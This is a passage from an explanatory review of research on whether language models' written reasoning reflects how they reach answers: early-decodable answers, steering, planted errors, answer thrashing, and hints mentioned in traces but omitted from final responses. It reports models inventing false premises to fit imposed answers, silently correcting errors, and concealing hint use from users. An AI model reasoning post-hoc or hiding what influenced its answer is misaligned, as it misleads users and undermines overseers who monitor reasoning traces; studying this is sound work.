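Cox and colleagues attribute the differences between tasks to how much the models need their reasoning. A model can recognise an iPhone at Iwo Jima as absurd while it reads the question, but to put three books in order it has to combine several clues, and it does some of that work in the trace. This explanation fits the tasks at the two ends of the table better than those in the middle, since reasoning helped almost as much on sports as on logical deduction, but the sports answers were much easier to read in advance. The pattern also doesn't hold across models. On logical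 deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning, 24 points, but its answers were also the easiest to read in advance. Perhaps its initial answer was usually right and reasoning corrected the rest, but the experiment doesn't test that.

A model may not have decided on an answer even when a probe can read it. When Cox and colleagues translated the probe's direction into vocabulary, they found general concepts such as "impossible" for the anachronism task. The probe therefore seems to detect a judgement about the question that leads to the answer, and the model might still abandon that judgement. The title of *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) makes the same distinction.

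Cox and colleagues also tested how easily the models' early answers could be changed. They took 50 correct responses for each model and task, replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, and asked for the answer. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most a fifth of the answers changed. Then they replaced the reasoning with an altered version that implied the opposite answer. On anachronisms, where the probes were nearly perfect, this changed between 52 and 78 percent of the answers. The models rarely needed their reasoning to reach an answer, but contrary reasoning could still change an answer that was readable before the first token.

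### Pushing the answer the other way

A probe might detect something that accompanies the answer without influencing it. To check, Cox and colleagues used *steering*, which means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations to push its behaviour one way. At one layer, for every token that the model wrote after the prompt, they added a multiple of the probe's direction:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\mathbf{w}$$

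A positive $\alpha$ pushes towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". The researchers pushed the model away from its correct answers, so each flip produced a wrong answer. For comparison, they also pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to $\mathbf{w}$.

Steering along the probe's direction flipped more answers than steering in a random direction for every model and task. The share of answers flipped by random steering levelled off at about half, which is what guessing would produce on a yes/no question. Strong enough steering in any direction can damage a model's reasoning until it guesses. The gap between the two kinds of steering was widest in the two largest models, mainly because random steering had little effect on them.

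This shows that the direction can influence the answer, but not that the model decided early. Cox and colleagues kept steering the model while it wrote its final answer, so they may simply have changed its choice of the last word. They acknowledge this and suggest that future work stop steering before the answer phrase. However, steering often changes the model's reasons as well as its answer, which a late effect on one word would not explain. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs* describes a similar effect in three model families. It identifies a direction that records the model's belief in each answer option, and steering towards an option made the model argue for it. It also reports less post-hoc reasoning on questions that needed step-by-step mathematics.

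The results were weaker for GPT-OSS 20B, the only reasoning model Cox and colleagues tested. Its answers were much harder to predict in advance on three of the four tasks. On the anachronisms task, the AUROC was still above 0.9, but steering flipped hardly any more answers than the random baseline. Cox and colleagues suspect that training a model to reason makes its answer depend more on the trace. If so, a probe could find an early answer that has little effect on the model's final answer.

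### Following a hint through the trace

Hint tests are another way to study timing, because the experimenter knows which answer the prompt favours. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained a probe to recover the hinted option from activations at different points in the trace, using only traces that did not openly mention the hint. Their clearest example is Qwen3-8B on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, with a hint attributed to an expert. The probe identified the hinted option 99 percent of the time at the start of the trace, close to 25 percent in the middle (chance with four options), and 95 percent by the end.

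The curve shows when information about the hint is present in the model's activations, not when the model commits to the hinted option. At the end of the trace, the probe recovered the hint well even when the model had rejected that option. The curve therefore doesn't establish that the model set the hint aside, reasoned, and then came back to it. The high starting value is unsurprising because the model had only just read the hint. The dip is ambiguous because the hint stays in the model's input, so the model can use it again even if the current activations hold no sign of it. The curve also comes from one model, one dataset and one kind of hint.

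Mirtaheri and Belkin came closer to measuring commitment. They used a different probe to predict, from activations before the reasoning trace, whether the model would switch to the hinted answer. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.82 across their models, datasets and hint types. The outcome was therefore partly predictable before any reasoning, but much less predictable than the answers to Cox and colleagues' easiest questions.

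An arithmetic example shows what reasoning towards a hinted answer can look like from inside. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the value of 5 × cos(23423), rounded down, and mentioned that the user had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model had no calculator and could not work out the cosine itself. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8, multiplied by 5 and arrived at 4. The researchers traced which internal features had influenced each token and found that the 0.8 depended on the user's 4. The model had worked backwards, finding the number that gives 4 when multiplied by 5. (In radians the cosine is about 0.755, and the correct answer is 3.)

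The written calculation runs forwards, and each line agrees with the next. It contains no trace of a revised conclusion because the model never had another answer to abandon. Someone with a calculator could catch the false cosine value, but nothing in the wording shows that the model worked backwards from the answer to get it. The example proves that a model can invent a step to reach a given result, though a single traced case can't show how often this happens.

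A model that follows a hint has not always settled on the hinted answer before it starts reasoning. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, measured a model's confidence in its eventual answer after each step of reasoning. They expected high confidence from the outset whenever a hint had changed the answer. The full reasoning models mostly behaved that way, and QwQ-32B did so even in traces that acknowledged the hint. But in some smaller *distilled* models, which developers train on the output of a stronger reasoning model, confidence in the hinted answer rose during the trace even though the trace never acknowledged the hint. Whether reasoning was post-hoc therefore did not determine whether it was faithful.

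### Interrupting the model

Before researchers began probing activations for early answers, they mostly altered the reasoning trace. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut traces short in some tests and inserted mistakes in others, then checked whether the model's answer changed. If it stayed the same, the rest of the reasoning had probably not been necessary. Dependence on the trace varied widely with the task and model size. The models they tested are now old, but later studies still use versions of both tests.

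Inserting mistakes into a worked solution can make the important reasoning seem to happen late when the model is mostly copying a stated answer. Garcia (2026) showed this in *The Last Word Often Wins*, using school maths problems whose worked solutions usually end with a line such as "The answer is 24". When he corrupted the last third of each solution, the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model fell by 76 percentage points. When he removed the answer line and repeated the test, accuracy fell by only 4 points.

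The same flaw can make reasoning look unimportant. When Garcia corrupted the reasoning steps but kept a correct answer line, the model still got 95 percent right. A researcher who didn't notice the line could conclude that the answer had been fixed all along. When the steps were correct but the answer line was wrong, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model followed the wrong line every time. Larger models did this less often, and one with 32 billion parameters did it only 1 percent of the time.

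The findings above concern how a model reads a finished solution. To see when the answer forms as a model writes, Garcia had two small models solve 200 problems and interrupted them after each step. The 3-billion-parameter model gave the right answer 2 percent of the time after one step, 14 percent after two, 27 percent after three and 56 percent after the full solution. Of the problems each model eventually got right, the 3-billion-parameter model could already answer 3.5 percent after the first step, and the 7-billion-parameter model could answer 4.1 percent.

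Garcia concludes that these answers are rarely fixed early. This doesn't contradict Cox and colleagues, whose tasks were very different. Without reasoning, both of Garcia's models solved only 1.5 percent of the problems, so they had almost no correct answers to commit to in advance. The test also counts only correct answers, so it would miss a model that had fixed on a wrong one. It shows that the written steps help produce the answer on problems a model can't solve without them.

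Lewis-Lim and colleagues asked models for an answer before and after reasoning, using questions on common sense, law-school reasoning and graduate science. Ordinary instruction-tuned models changed their answer in 25 percent of cases and full reasoning models in 24 percent, but distilled models changed theirs in 65 percent. Many of the distilled models' changes probably replaced a guess rather than a settled view, since these models were much less certain at the start. An unchanged answer is also hard to interpret, because the model may have ignored its reasoning or used it to consider the alternatives and confirm its first answer.

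### Large reasoning models

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger open models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). They used easy questions from MMLU, most of which require only recall, and difficult graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond. At each point in the trace, they tried to predict the final answer with a probe and by forcing the model to answer. They also showed the trace so far to a *monitor*, a second model that judged whether the text had reached a conclusion.

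On the easy questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, while the monitor became accurate only later. Boppana and colleagues measured this gap by comparing how fast each method improved over the trace. A value near zero means that the answer became readable in the text about as fast as it became available inside the model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. GPT-OSS scored 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond, so its text lagged behind its activations even on hard questions.

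When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what "New World Order" had meant, it wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe's confidence in one option stayed above 90 percent throughout. On a question about Python, the probe first predicted the answer that would be right for Python 2. The model then wrote that the question was about Python 3, and the probe's prediction changed at around the same time. Steady high confidence was common on easy questions. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, the probe's confidence started at 90 percent or more and never fell below that level.

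In the DeepSeek-R1 family, larger models' answers were more readable at the start of MMLU traces, presumably because larger models can answer more of the questions without reasoning. Whether a question is easy enough to settle in advance therefore depends on the model, and findings about small models may understate how early large ones settle on answers to the same questions.

The kind of probe also matters. In Boppana and colleagues' study, simple linear probes on single tokens did little better than chance, but a probe that combines information from many tokens succeeded. Cox and colleagues used a simple single-token probe on GPT-OSS 20B, so their weak results may be partly due to the probe. When a probe finds no early answer, the model may still have one in a form the probe can't detect.

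Some decisions nevertheless seem to form very late. In *Why2Speak* (2026), models had to decide whether to act or abstain. During the first three-quarters of the reasoning, probes on the activations predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.68, no better than a text-only baseline. The AUROC reached 0.976 at the end. *Why2Speak* also warns that a probe at the end may merely read a conclusion the model has already written down. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* cites another study in which precise answers became readable only one or two steps before the reasoning ended.

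Outsiders can't probe a closed model such as Claude because they lack access to its activations, but they can still tamper with its written reasoning. Saffarini, in *Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, inserted errors into the reasoning of eleven frontier models. In roughly a fifth of trials, the answer stayed the same even though the model could repeat the corrupted reasoning when asked. Saffarini concludes that the reasoning did not drive the answer in those cases. But an unchanged answer doesn't by itself show that the model had decided in advance, because a model can also keep the right answer by silently correcting the error, as Phan and colleagues' models often did with planted sums.

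### Reasoning that continues after the answer is fixed

A model that settles on an answer partway through often keeps writing. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, located the point of decision in three recent open reasoning models, using mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate science. They cut each trace after every sentence, forced an answer, and recorded the model's confidence $p_i$ in whatever it answered after sentence $i$. They then looked for the sentence with the largest jump:

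$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

The *commitment boundary* is the sentence in a reasoning trace where the model's confidence jumps the most. Every trace has a largest jump, even one in which confidence rises slowly, so a boundary doesn't by itself show that the model decided suddenly. But for GPT-OSS 20B on competition mathematics, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the size of the next largest. Gemma 4 usually reached the boundary after 13 to 23 percent of its reasoning tokens, depending on the dataset, and GPT-OSS after 43 to 68 percent.

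These figures exclude questions that the model answered correctly without reasoning. Scalena and colleagues also dropped traces in which reasoning raised the model's confidence in the correct answer by less than 50 percentage points. The figures therefore show when a model decides on questions where reasoning helps a great deal, but not how often it decides before reasoning.

To test whether the later text matters, Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in GPT-OSS's reasoning on problems from a hard mathematics competition. The answer stayed the same in 61 percent of runs when they cut the trace at the boundary and changed 20 percent of the numbers before it, and in 95 percent when they kept the whole trace and changed 20 percent of the numbers after the boundary. Changing half the later numbers altered the answer in 28 percent of runs, so their conclusion that the later steps have little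 or no influence on the answer goes too far. The comparison also favours that conclusion, because when only the later numbers were changed, the model could still read the intact reasoning that had led to its answer. The later text seems to affect the answer, but much less than the earlier text does.

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared when nine open models committed to an answer internally with when they wrote it, using seven sets of reasoning problems. They used a *logit lens*, which converts activations from partway through the network into probabilities for the next token. They counted a model as committed once the correct answer's probability passed 0.3, and as having written its answer once the correct answer appeared in the text. The two measures agreed on 61.9 percent of steps on average.

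Li and colleagues sorted about 168,000 detected mismatches into types. In 58.0 percent of them, the internal signal barely moved while the model went on writing. They interpret these steps as reasoning that continues after the model has settled on its answer. Replacing the text of the clearest such steps left accuracy almost unchanged, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more, which supports this interpretation.

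The 61.9 percent figure is less dependable. It tracks only the correct answer, so a model that has settled firmly on a wrong one counts as uncommitted. It also averages very different results. On one set of exam questions, the three Qwen 2.5 models scored 90 percent agreement at 7 billion parameters, 19 percent at 14 billion and 90 percent again at 32 billion. Commitment is unlikely to drop and then recover this sharply as models grow, so the measure may reflect something else, such as how each model formats its answers. The evidence that much late reasoning is unnecessary is stronger than the evidence about exactly how often text and commitment diverge.

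Li and colleagues also looked for silent corrections, in which the internal signal and the text disagree for a while and then agree again. These made up 5.2 percent of the detections, but in the set of traces they audited for overlap, every one also fitted another category. These detections are possible, not confirmed, cases of unannounced revision.

Scalena and colleagues have better evidence that models replace one answer with another. In many of GPT-OSS's traces on competition mathematics, the model gave a different answer when interrupted before the boundary, with an average confidence of 0.69, and later dropped it. Traces with such abandoned answers averaged 688 tokens, against 306 for those that went straight to the final answer. Most of the abandoned answers recurred when the model attempted the same problem again, so they weren't random. Researchers therefore know what the earlier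 answer was and roughly where the model gave it up, but they learned this by stopping the model and prompting it for an answer. The earlier answer may never have appeared in the uninterrupted trace.

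## What marks does a changed answer leave in the reasoning?

Some researchers have read ordinary traces to find out what marks an abandoned answer leaves. Others have forced the model to change its answer, so that they knew which one it had given up.

### Eight signs of unfaithful reasoning

*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed list of signs. In the study, two experts in language-model reasoning judged whether 1,183 traces were faithful. Four models had written the traces while answering questions on logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biomedicine. The experts labelled 389 traces unfaithful and attributed about 42 percent of these to post-hoc reasoning and nearly all the rest to *spurious reasoning chains*, whose steps have no real connection to the question or the answer. The paper lists four signs for each of these two types of unfaithfulness.

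| Group | Sign | What the annotators looked for | Share of group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc | Selective explanation bias | Much detail for the chosen answer, little for the others | 42.0% |
| Post-hoc | Lack of transparent post-answer analysis | Incomplete or perfunctory treatment of rejected options | 25.5% |
| Post-hoc | Confidence without substantive justification | Certainty without enough evidence | 18.1% |
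| Post-hoc | Revision of prior conclusions | Earlier steps bent to suit the final answer | 14.4% |
| Spurious | Step skipping | A jump over essential steps | 47.7% |
| Spurious | Weak or irrelevant justification | Reasons with little bearing on the options | 26.1% |
| Spurious | Unjustified reversal of conclusions | Earlier claims overturned without explanation | Unclear |
| Spurious | Invalid reasoning chains | Mostly incoherent or irrelevant steps | Unclear |

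Two of these signs involve a change of conclusion. In a *revision of prior conclusions*, the model modifies, contradicts or distorts earlier steps "primarily to align with the predetermined final answer". In an *unjustified reversal of conclusions*, it overturns or revises earlier claims "without providing explicit reasoning for the change". An annotator can find an unexplained reversal by reading the trace. But to call it a revision of prior conclusions, the annotator must also know that the answer was predetermined, and the text doesn't show that. The definition of a revision also fits these models poorly, because they can contradict or restate an earlier step but can't modify it.

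The share of unjustified reversals is unclear because the paper's statistics use different names from its definitions. The statistics list 13.6 percent of the spurious group under "omission of clear justification" and 12.5 percent under "post-answer weakening", but the paper defines neither term. Judging by the order of the list, "omission of clear justification" is probably the unjustified reversal, although the name suggests something else. If so, the two signs that involve a changed conclusion cover about one in seven of the unfaithful traces.

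Selective explanation is three times as common among the post-hoc cases as revision of prior conclusions, but it isn't left over from an earlier answer. A reasoning trace that contains mostly reasons for its answer and little about the alternatives is consistent with that answer throughout.

These percentages describe how two readers sorted suspicious texts. The readers had no access to the models' activations, so they judged whether a trace was post-hoc from its text alone. They would have labelled post-hoc reasoning without visible signs as faithful, and they may have labelled some honest changes of mind as unfaithful. We therefore can't use the figures to estimate how often post-hoc reasoning leaves a mark, or how often the same mark appears without it. The readers agreed closely (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.81 to 0.97), but they had discussed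 their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't settle. Shen and colleagues leave comparing the signs with what happens inside the models to future work.

### A reversal that probably isn't one

One of their published examples shows how easily a reader can see a reversal where there is none. The question was what "coma" originally stood for. Two of the options gave "Cessation Of Motor Activity", and the third was that the word did not originally stand for anything. The model wrote that "coma" comes from a Greek word for deep sleep and has kept that meaning. It concluded that the word had never stood for "cessation of motor activity" or any other phrase, and correctly chose the third option.

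The annotators labelled this trace unfaithful for "Overturning previous reasoning without giving any explanation", and pointed to the step about the word's constant meaning and the two steps after it. But the model doesn't seem to have overturned anything. The question is whether "coma" began as an acronym. A word inherited from Greek did not, so the etymology supports the answer. The annotators may have read "stand for" as "mean", in which case "deep sleep" looks like an answer the model proposed and then dropped. "Deep sleep" was not one of the options, though, so the trace contains no sign of a different choice.

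Another example has better candidates for leftovers from an earlier answer. The question is about a New Yorker who became famous in the mid-1980s for a controversial act, and it ends, "His name is 'Bernie' what?" The model correctly chose "Goetz", but it wrote in its reasoning that Bernie Madoff's fraud became public in the mid-2000s and that this "fits the timeline mentioned in the question", although the dates are two decades apart. It also wrote that the answer must start with "Bernie", which would allow the option "Bernie Madoff" but exclude "Goetz", which was listed without a first name. Both sentences would fit reasoning that was going to conclude with Madoff.

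The annotators objected instead that the model presented several candidates without giving a reason for its final choice. Even the two odd sentences don't prove that the model ever favoured Madoff, since it could have written them just by comparing dates carelessly. One way to check would have been to interrupt the trace at that point and ask for an answer, as Scalena and colleagues did with other models.

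### When experimenters force the change

Cox and colleagues examined traces in which steering had flipped a correct answer to a wrong one, so the answer had certainly changed. They used another model, GPT-5-mini, to judge whether each trace contained a false premise and whether its conclusion followed from its stated premises. The table shows the verdicts on 200 traces picked at random to test the judge's consistency.

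| | Conclusion follows | Conclusion does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| **All premises true** | Sound reasoning: 2.5% | Unsupported conclusion: 20% |
| **At least one premise false** | Invented support: 23.5% | Incoherent reasoning: 54% |

Cox and colleagues call the unsupported conclusions *non-entailment*, the invented support *confabulation*, and the incoherent cases *hallucination*. Sound reasoning shouldn't lead to a wrong answer, so the judge probably misclassified the five traces in that cell. When the judge reclassified the same 200 traces, 81.5 percent kept their labels, and the incoherent share rose to 61 percent. The sample mixes weak and strong steering, and incoherence became more common as the steering got stronger, so these rates don't carry over to models that change their answers without interference.

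Their example of invented support is a question about whether a sentence on sport is plausible. Without steering, the model stated a true premise and correctly said no. When the researchers steered it towards "yes", it wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and concluded that the sentence was plausible. The premise is false but fits the new answer, so a reader who knew nothing about Messi would find nothing wrong with the argument.

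When a conclusion is unsupported, the reasoning can still contain premises left over from the old answer. In one question, a stand sells three fruits, limes are the cheapest, and the model has to say whether "Limes is the cheapest" is plausible. When steered away from the correct answer, Gemma 2 2B still wrote that limes were the cheapest and that papayas cost more, but then answered that the statement was implausible. Those premises fit the answer the model gave without steering and contradict the one it gave here. The claim about Messi isn't a leftover, because it was never part of the old answer.

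The judge's categories don't match this distinction exactly, because a model can invent a reason and leave the evidence against it in the same sentence. In a question about golfers, a steered model wrote, "Mel finished above Ada, which means Ada finished above Mel." The judge classified this as invented support, since the second half is false and the model's conclusion follows from it. But the first half is copied correctly from the question and supports the original answer.

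Cox and colleagues interpret the unsupported conclusions as a sign that the answer came from a process that bypassed the written reasoning. But their steering continued into the final answer, so it may only have changed "plausible" to "implausible" there.

On either reading, the leftover correctly shows that another answer was displaced. But it doesn't show post-hoc reasoning, because the model's reasons about the limes support the displaced answer, not the stated one. The Messi trace is much closer to rationalisation, since the model produced a reason to suit an answer the experimenters had imposed, and that trace contains no leftover. If this holds more generally, checking for leftovers will find only the cases in which a model failed to adapt its reasons to its answer.

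### Recovering from an error without admitting it

Experimenters can also change an intermediate result and see whether the model corrects it. Yee, Li and colleagues did this with three models that are now old in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024). They took each model's correct solutions to school maths problems, altered a number, deleted everything after it, and had the same model continue. Then they checked by hand whether the model reached the right answer and whether the text showed how.

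In one problem, a farm has 10 acres that each produce 5 tons of grapes. The researchers changed the 5 to a 7 in the model's solution. The model continued with "10 acres * 5 tons/acre = 50 tons" and solved the problem without mentioning the 7. The wrong number stays in the trace, where a reader can see that it contradicts the next sentence.

A more revealing trace appears in a word problem about three girls' money. Carmen has $100, Samantha has $25 more than Carmen, and Daisy has $50 more than Samantha. The researchers changed Samantha's amount in the solution from $125 to $123 in two places, and the model added $50 to get $173 for Daisy. In the final sum, it restored Samantha's $125 without comment but kept Daisy's $173, so its total was $398 instead of $400. Daisy's figure makes sense only if Samantha has $123. As with Herod's grief in Matthew, this leftover detail means a careful reader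 could work out that an earlier version had contained $123, even if someone deleted every mention of it.

The table gives the results for one set of problems, GSM8K, when the researchers made a number too large by 1 or by 101.

| Model | Size of error | Recovered, correction shown | Recovered, no correction shown | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1 | 51% | 28% | 21% |
| GPT-4 | 101 | 81% | 17% | 2% |
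| Claude 3 Opus | 1 | 3% | 65% | 32% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 101 | 2% | 88% | 10% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1 | 3% | 29% | 68% |
| Llama 3 70B | 101 | 7% | 72% | 21% |

All three models recovered more often from the larger error, which is easier to notice. When recovering from it, GPT-4 made visible corrections more often, whereas Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 mostly reached the right answer without a visible correction.

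The table understates how often the models revised a number without saying so. Yee and colleagues call a recovery "faithful" if the model comments on the error, silently redoes the calculation, or writes the correct value straight after the wrong one. Only a comment announces the revision, so the "correction shown" column includes some unannounced recoveries. The paper's main results don't separate these from the announced ones.

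Whether a model corrects itself openly also depends on its instructions. Yee and colleagues added a phrase about taking care to notice and fix mistakes to the reasoning's opening, "Let's think step by step." On GSM8K, this raised Claude 3 Opus's visible corrections from 3 to 16 percent. If a model changes its answer without saying so, that is therefore only weak evidence that its reasoning was suspect.

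Experiments with planted errors probably exaggerate how often models silently correct errors in ordinary use. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* reported no silent corrections in ordinary use on questions that the models had probably not seen in training. Yee and colleagues examined 74 flawed solutions that GPT-4 had written without interference. In six of them, the model tried to skip intermediate steps, which the researchers considered similar to silent recovery. Because the sample contained only flawed solutions, it doesn't show how often a model silently repairs its own mistakes.

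### Do newer models say "wait"?

Models trained to reason express doubt readily. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open reasoning models on problems that all nine could solve. They interrupted each model's own trace at five points, inserted text, and let the model continue. The insertions included a faulty step, an invented mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia and a correct step written by another model. Most of the models nearly always recovered.

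A classifier then labelled whether each of the next twenty sentences expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning. In undisturbed traces, about 15 percent of sentences did. The rate jumped right after an insertion, most of all when the inserted text was wrong or irrelevant, and returned to normal within about five sentences. The doubt rate was only slightly higher in traces that ended with the right answer.

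The models sometimes expressed doubt about correct text. One wrote "Wait, actually, that's correct" after a valid step from another model, then continued. Such a "wait" may be a reaction to an unfamiliar style, so it isn't a reliable sign that the model has changed its conclusion.

When von Recum and colleagues added the word "Wait" after an insertion in logic problems, the models recovered more often. If the inserted text was the start of an unrelated train of thought, the share of problems on which most attempts succeeded rose by about 20 percentage points at the earliest interruption point. If it was a faulty reasoning step, the gain was less than one point. So the word can help a model return to the problem, but it made almost no difference when the model had to reject a wrong step.

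von Recum and colleagues did not count how many recoveries came without any expression of doubt, so their results can't replace the older rates of silent recovery. Phan and colleagues' planted sums show that silent recovery still happens in reasoning models, at least between the trace and the final response.

### Computing one answer and writing another

A stranger mark appears in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), the document in which the company reports its tests of that model. During training, the model sometimes switched back and forth between two answers, which Anthropic calls *answer thrashing*. In the published transcript, the model has to find the area S of a triangle from the equation

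$$-\tfrac{1}{2}S = -12$$

which gives S = 24. The model works this out repeatedly, but keeps writing that the answer is 48. It comments on the slip ("I keep writing 48 by accident"), corrects it, and makes it again. The transcript ends with a short, correct derivation of S = 24, followed by a boxed answer of 48.

A reader who saw only those last lines would find an unsupported conclusion like the one about the limes. Here we know much more about where the answer came from. The problem had a wrong label in training, so the model had received a higher reward for answering 48. Anthropic traced the 48 back to an internal feature that promotes "48" and was already active while the model read the problem. A second tool, which describes activations in words, gave the explanation "the standard answer is 48". Both results suggest that the model had memorised the answer.

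In this case, the leftover does point to an answer that was in place before the reasoning began. But the derivation is not a post-hoc defence of that answer, 48, because it leads to 24. The model reasoned correctly and then wrote the memorised answer anyway.

In the system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimates that answer thrashing occurs in roughly one in ten thousand training transcripts, and about 70 percent less often in that model's training than in Opus 4.6's. The company doesn't expect it to occur at an appreciable rate in real use. The model usually recovers and gives the user the correct output, but it occasionally gives up and returns something like an empty list.

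The later system card also revises the explanation. Anthropic first blamed wrongly labelled answers, but after finding thrashing over other things, such as variable names in code, it now suspects memorised sequences more generally. A model that keeps writing the wrong variable name hasn't committed to a conclusion. If a model derives 24 but answers 48, the cause could be a memorised answer or a slip over a familiar string of text, and telling which requires evidence from training or from inside the model.

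### Which kinds of leftover have researchers counted?

The table sorts the evidence by type of leftover. The counts come from different models and methods, so they aren't comparable with one another.

| Type | Example | What researchers have counted |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | A farm's yield is 7 tons per acre, then 5 | Shen and colleagues: revision of prior conclusions in 14.4% of traces labelled post-hoc. Yee and colleagues: recovery with no correction shown from 28% to 65% of small planted errors on GSM8K |
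| Unsupported conclusion | Limes are the cheapest, so "limes is the cheapest" is implausible | Cox and colleagues: 20% of 200 steered traces, counting only those with true premises |
| Framing | The opening presents the problem in a way that suits another option | No count in these studies |
| Tone | Confidence or doubt that suits another answer | von Recum and colleagues counted doubt, but not doubt left over from an abandoned answer |
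| Cross-reference | "As shown above", with nothing above that shows it | No count in these studies |

One of Shen and colleagues' example traces resembles the library memo in its framing. The model had to identify the main point of a passage complaining that public ceremonies for ancestors have gone too far and lack guidance and proper management. It wrote that the core issue was the need for better regulation, which fits the correct option, "Strengthening guidance and standardized management". It then shifted to the value of promoting traditional culture and chose an option about that. The annotators attributed the error to this shift. The sentence about regulation may be left over from an earlier preference for the correct option, but the chosen option also mentions guidance, so the mismatch is slight. A count of framing leftovers would need a rule for such cases. Kruthof's count of outdated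 descriptions in edited papers is the closest to such a count, but it covers rewritten documents and changed facts, not answers that a model abandoned while reasoning.

Tone could carry over from an abandoned answer, because a model tends to continue in the style of the text before it. von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase traces up to the point of interruption, keeping the content but removing most of the hedging. Only about 7 percent of the paraphrased sentences expressed doubt. When the original models resumed, they expressed doubt at almost the same rate, half of what was normal for them, and they solved fewer problems. A confident opening might therefore keep a trace sounding confident after the model has lost its grounds for confidence. The experiment doesn't test this, since the paraphrase changed the tone but not the conclusion.

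More local changes of tone fade quickly. Doubt triggered by an insertion was gone within about five sentences. Anthropic found something similar in the model's activations, averaged over 40 cases of answer thrashing. Activation patterns that Anthropic associates with words such as "stubborn" and "outraged" rose when the model first wrote the wrong answer and returned to their usual level once it recovered. If the wording changes in the same way as the activations, a reader would have to look for changes of tone close to where the answer changed.

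Cross-references left without a target are probably rare within a trace, because a model writing in a single pass can't go back and remove or rewrite the target, as Justice Ginsburg may have done in the health care case. If the model writes "as shown above" in a trace, whatever it showed is still there. A reference can lose its target when a model rewrites a document, or when the final response refers to a step that appears only in the trace, which the user may be unable to see.

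## What survives from the reasoning into the final response?

Most chatbot users read the response but never the reasoning trace. If the model dropped an answer while reasoning, they can find out only if the response contains some sign of that answer.

Reasoning traces and final responses look very different. In *ReasonFlux-PRM*, Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the two in large reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. In the traces, the models often went back to earlier steps, tried other approaches and revised their assumptions, and the steps did not fit together well as a whole. The responses were linear and polished, with little of this backtracking. One of their examples asks whether the Fourier transform of a signal is imaginary. The trace returns to the definition of the signal and contains a "Wait" before the conclusion. The response introduces a step-by-step solution, and its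 numbered steps lead directly to the answer.

Zou and colleagues describe such responses as "post-hoc generated", a label that fits any response written after the model has settled its answer in the trace. Such a response need not mislead anyone if its numbered steps are the ones that led to the answer in the trace. It becomes misleading when it gives different reasons, or when it presents a conclusion as straightforward even though the model reached it only after abandoning another.

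### What the response leaves out

Hint tests show how much the response can omit. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) followed up the keyword count described earlier by checking each case's trace and answer text separately. Twelve open models had answered exam questions with a misleading hint, and in 10,506 cases they gave the wrong answer the hint suggested. The table shows where hint-related words appeared.

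| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| **Trace mentions the hint** | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| **Trace doesn't mention it** | 0.5% | 11.8% |

When the trace mentioned the hint, the answer left it out 63 percent of the time. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the hint only in its trace in 19.6 percent of cases, while Step-3.5-Flash did so in 94.7 percent. GPT-OSS-120B followed the hint 819 times and mentioned it in 93 percent of its traces but in none of its answers.

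The type of hint also mattered. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the models mentioned it in both the trace and the answer in 58.8 percent of cases. When it was leaked or stolen information, they mentioned it only in the trace in 62.7 percent of cases. Young suggests, but doesn't test, that training may be responsible, since a model rewarded only for its final answer could learn to keep anything that looks suspicious out of it. Answers also leave out a lot of harmless material because they are much shorter than traces.

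The keyword method probably exaggerates the gap for some hints. Its word lists include "pattern", "source" and "evaluation", which can turn up in a trace of several thousand words for unrelated reasons. This is less of a problem for the leaked-information hints, whose keywords included "stolen" and "unauthorized", and the gap there was still large. The study also counts every answer that matched the hint, so it includes some cases where the model would have made the same mistake without the hint.

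These results suggest that a model can discuss something at length in its trace and leave no sign of it in the response, although they concern hints rather than abandoned conclusions. Sometimes the developer wants the model to leave something out. *K2-V2* (2025), the technical report on an open reasoning model, describes a test in which the model had to keep a password secret unless the user already knew it. While checking a user's guess, the model sometimes wrote the real password in its trace, then correctly withheld it in the response. The trace and the response differed even though the model had not revised a conclusion, so a researcher looking for revisions has to compare the conclusion in the trace with the one in the response.

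### When the conclusion carries over

*MamaReason* (Adewuyi, Moyondafoluwa and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for unfinished reasoning. The researchers adapted the open model Gemma 4 31B to diagnose problems in mothers and children, and tested two versions of it on 434 case descriptions. Each version could write up to 3,000 tokens. If it had not produced a usable answer by then, the researchers closed its reasoning and asked for a diagnosis.

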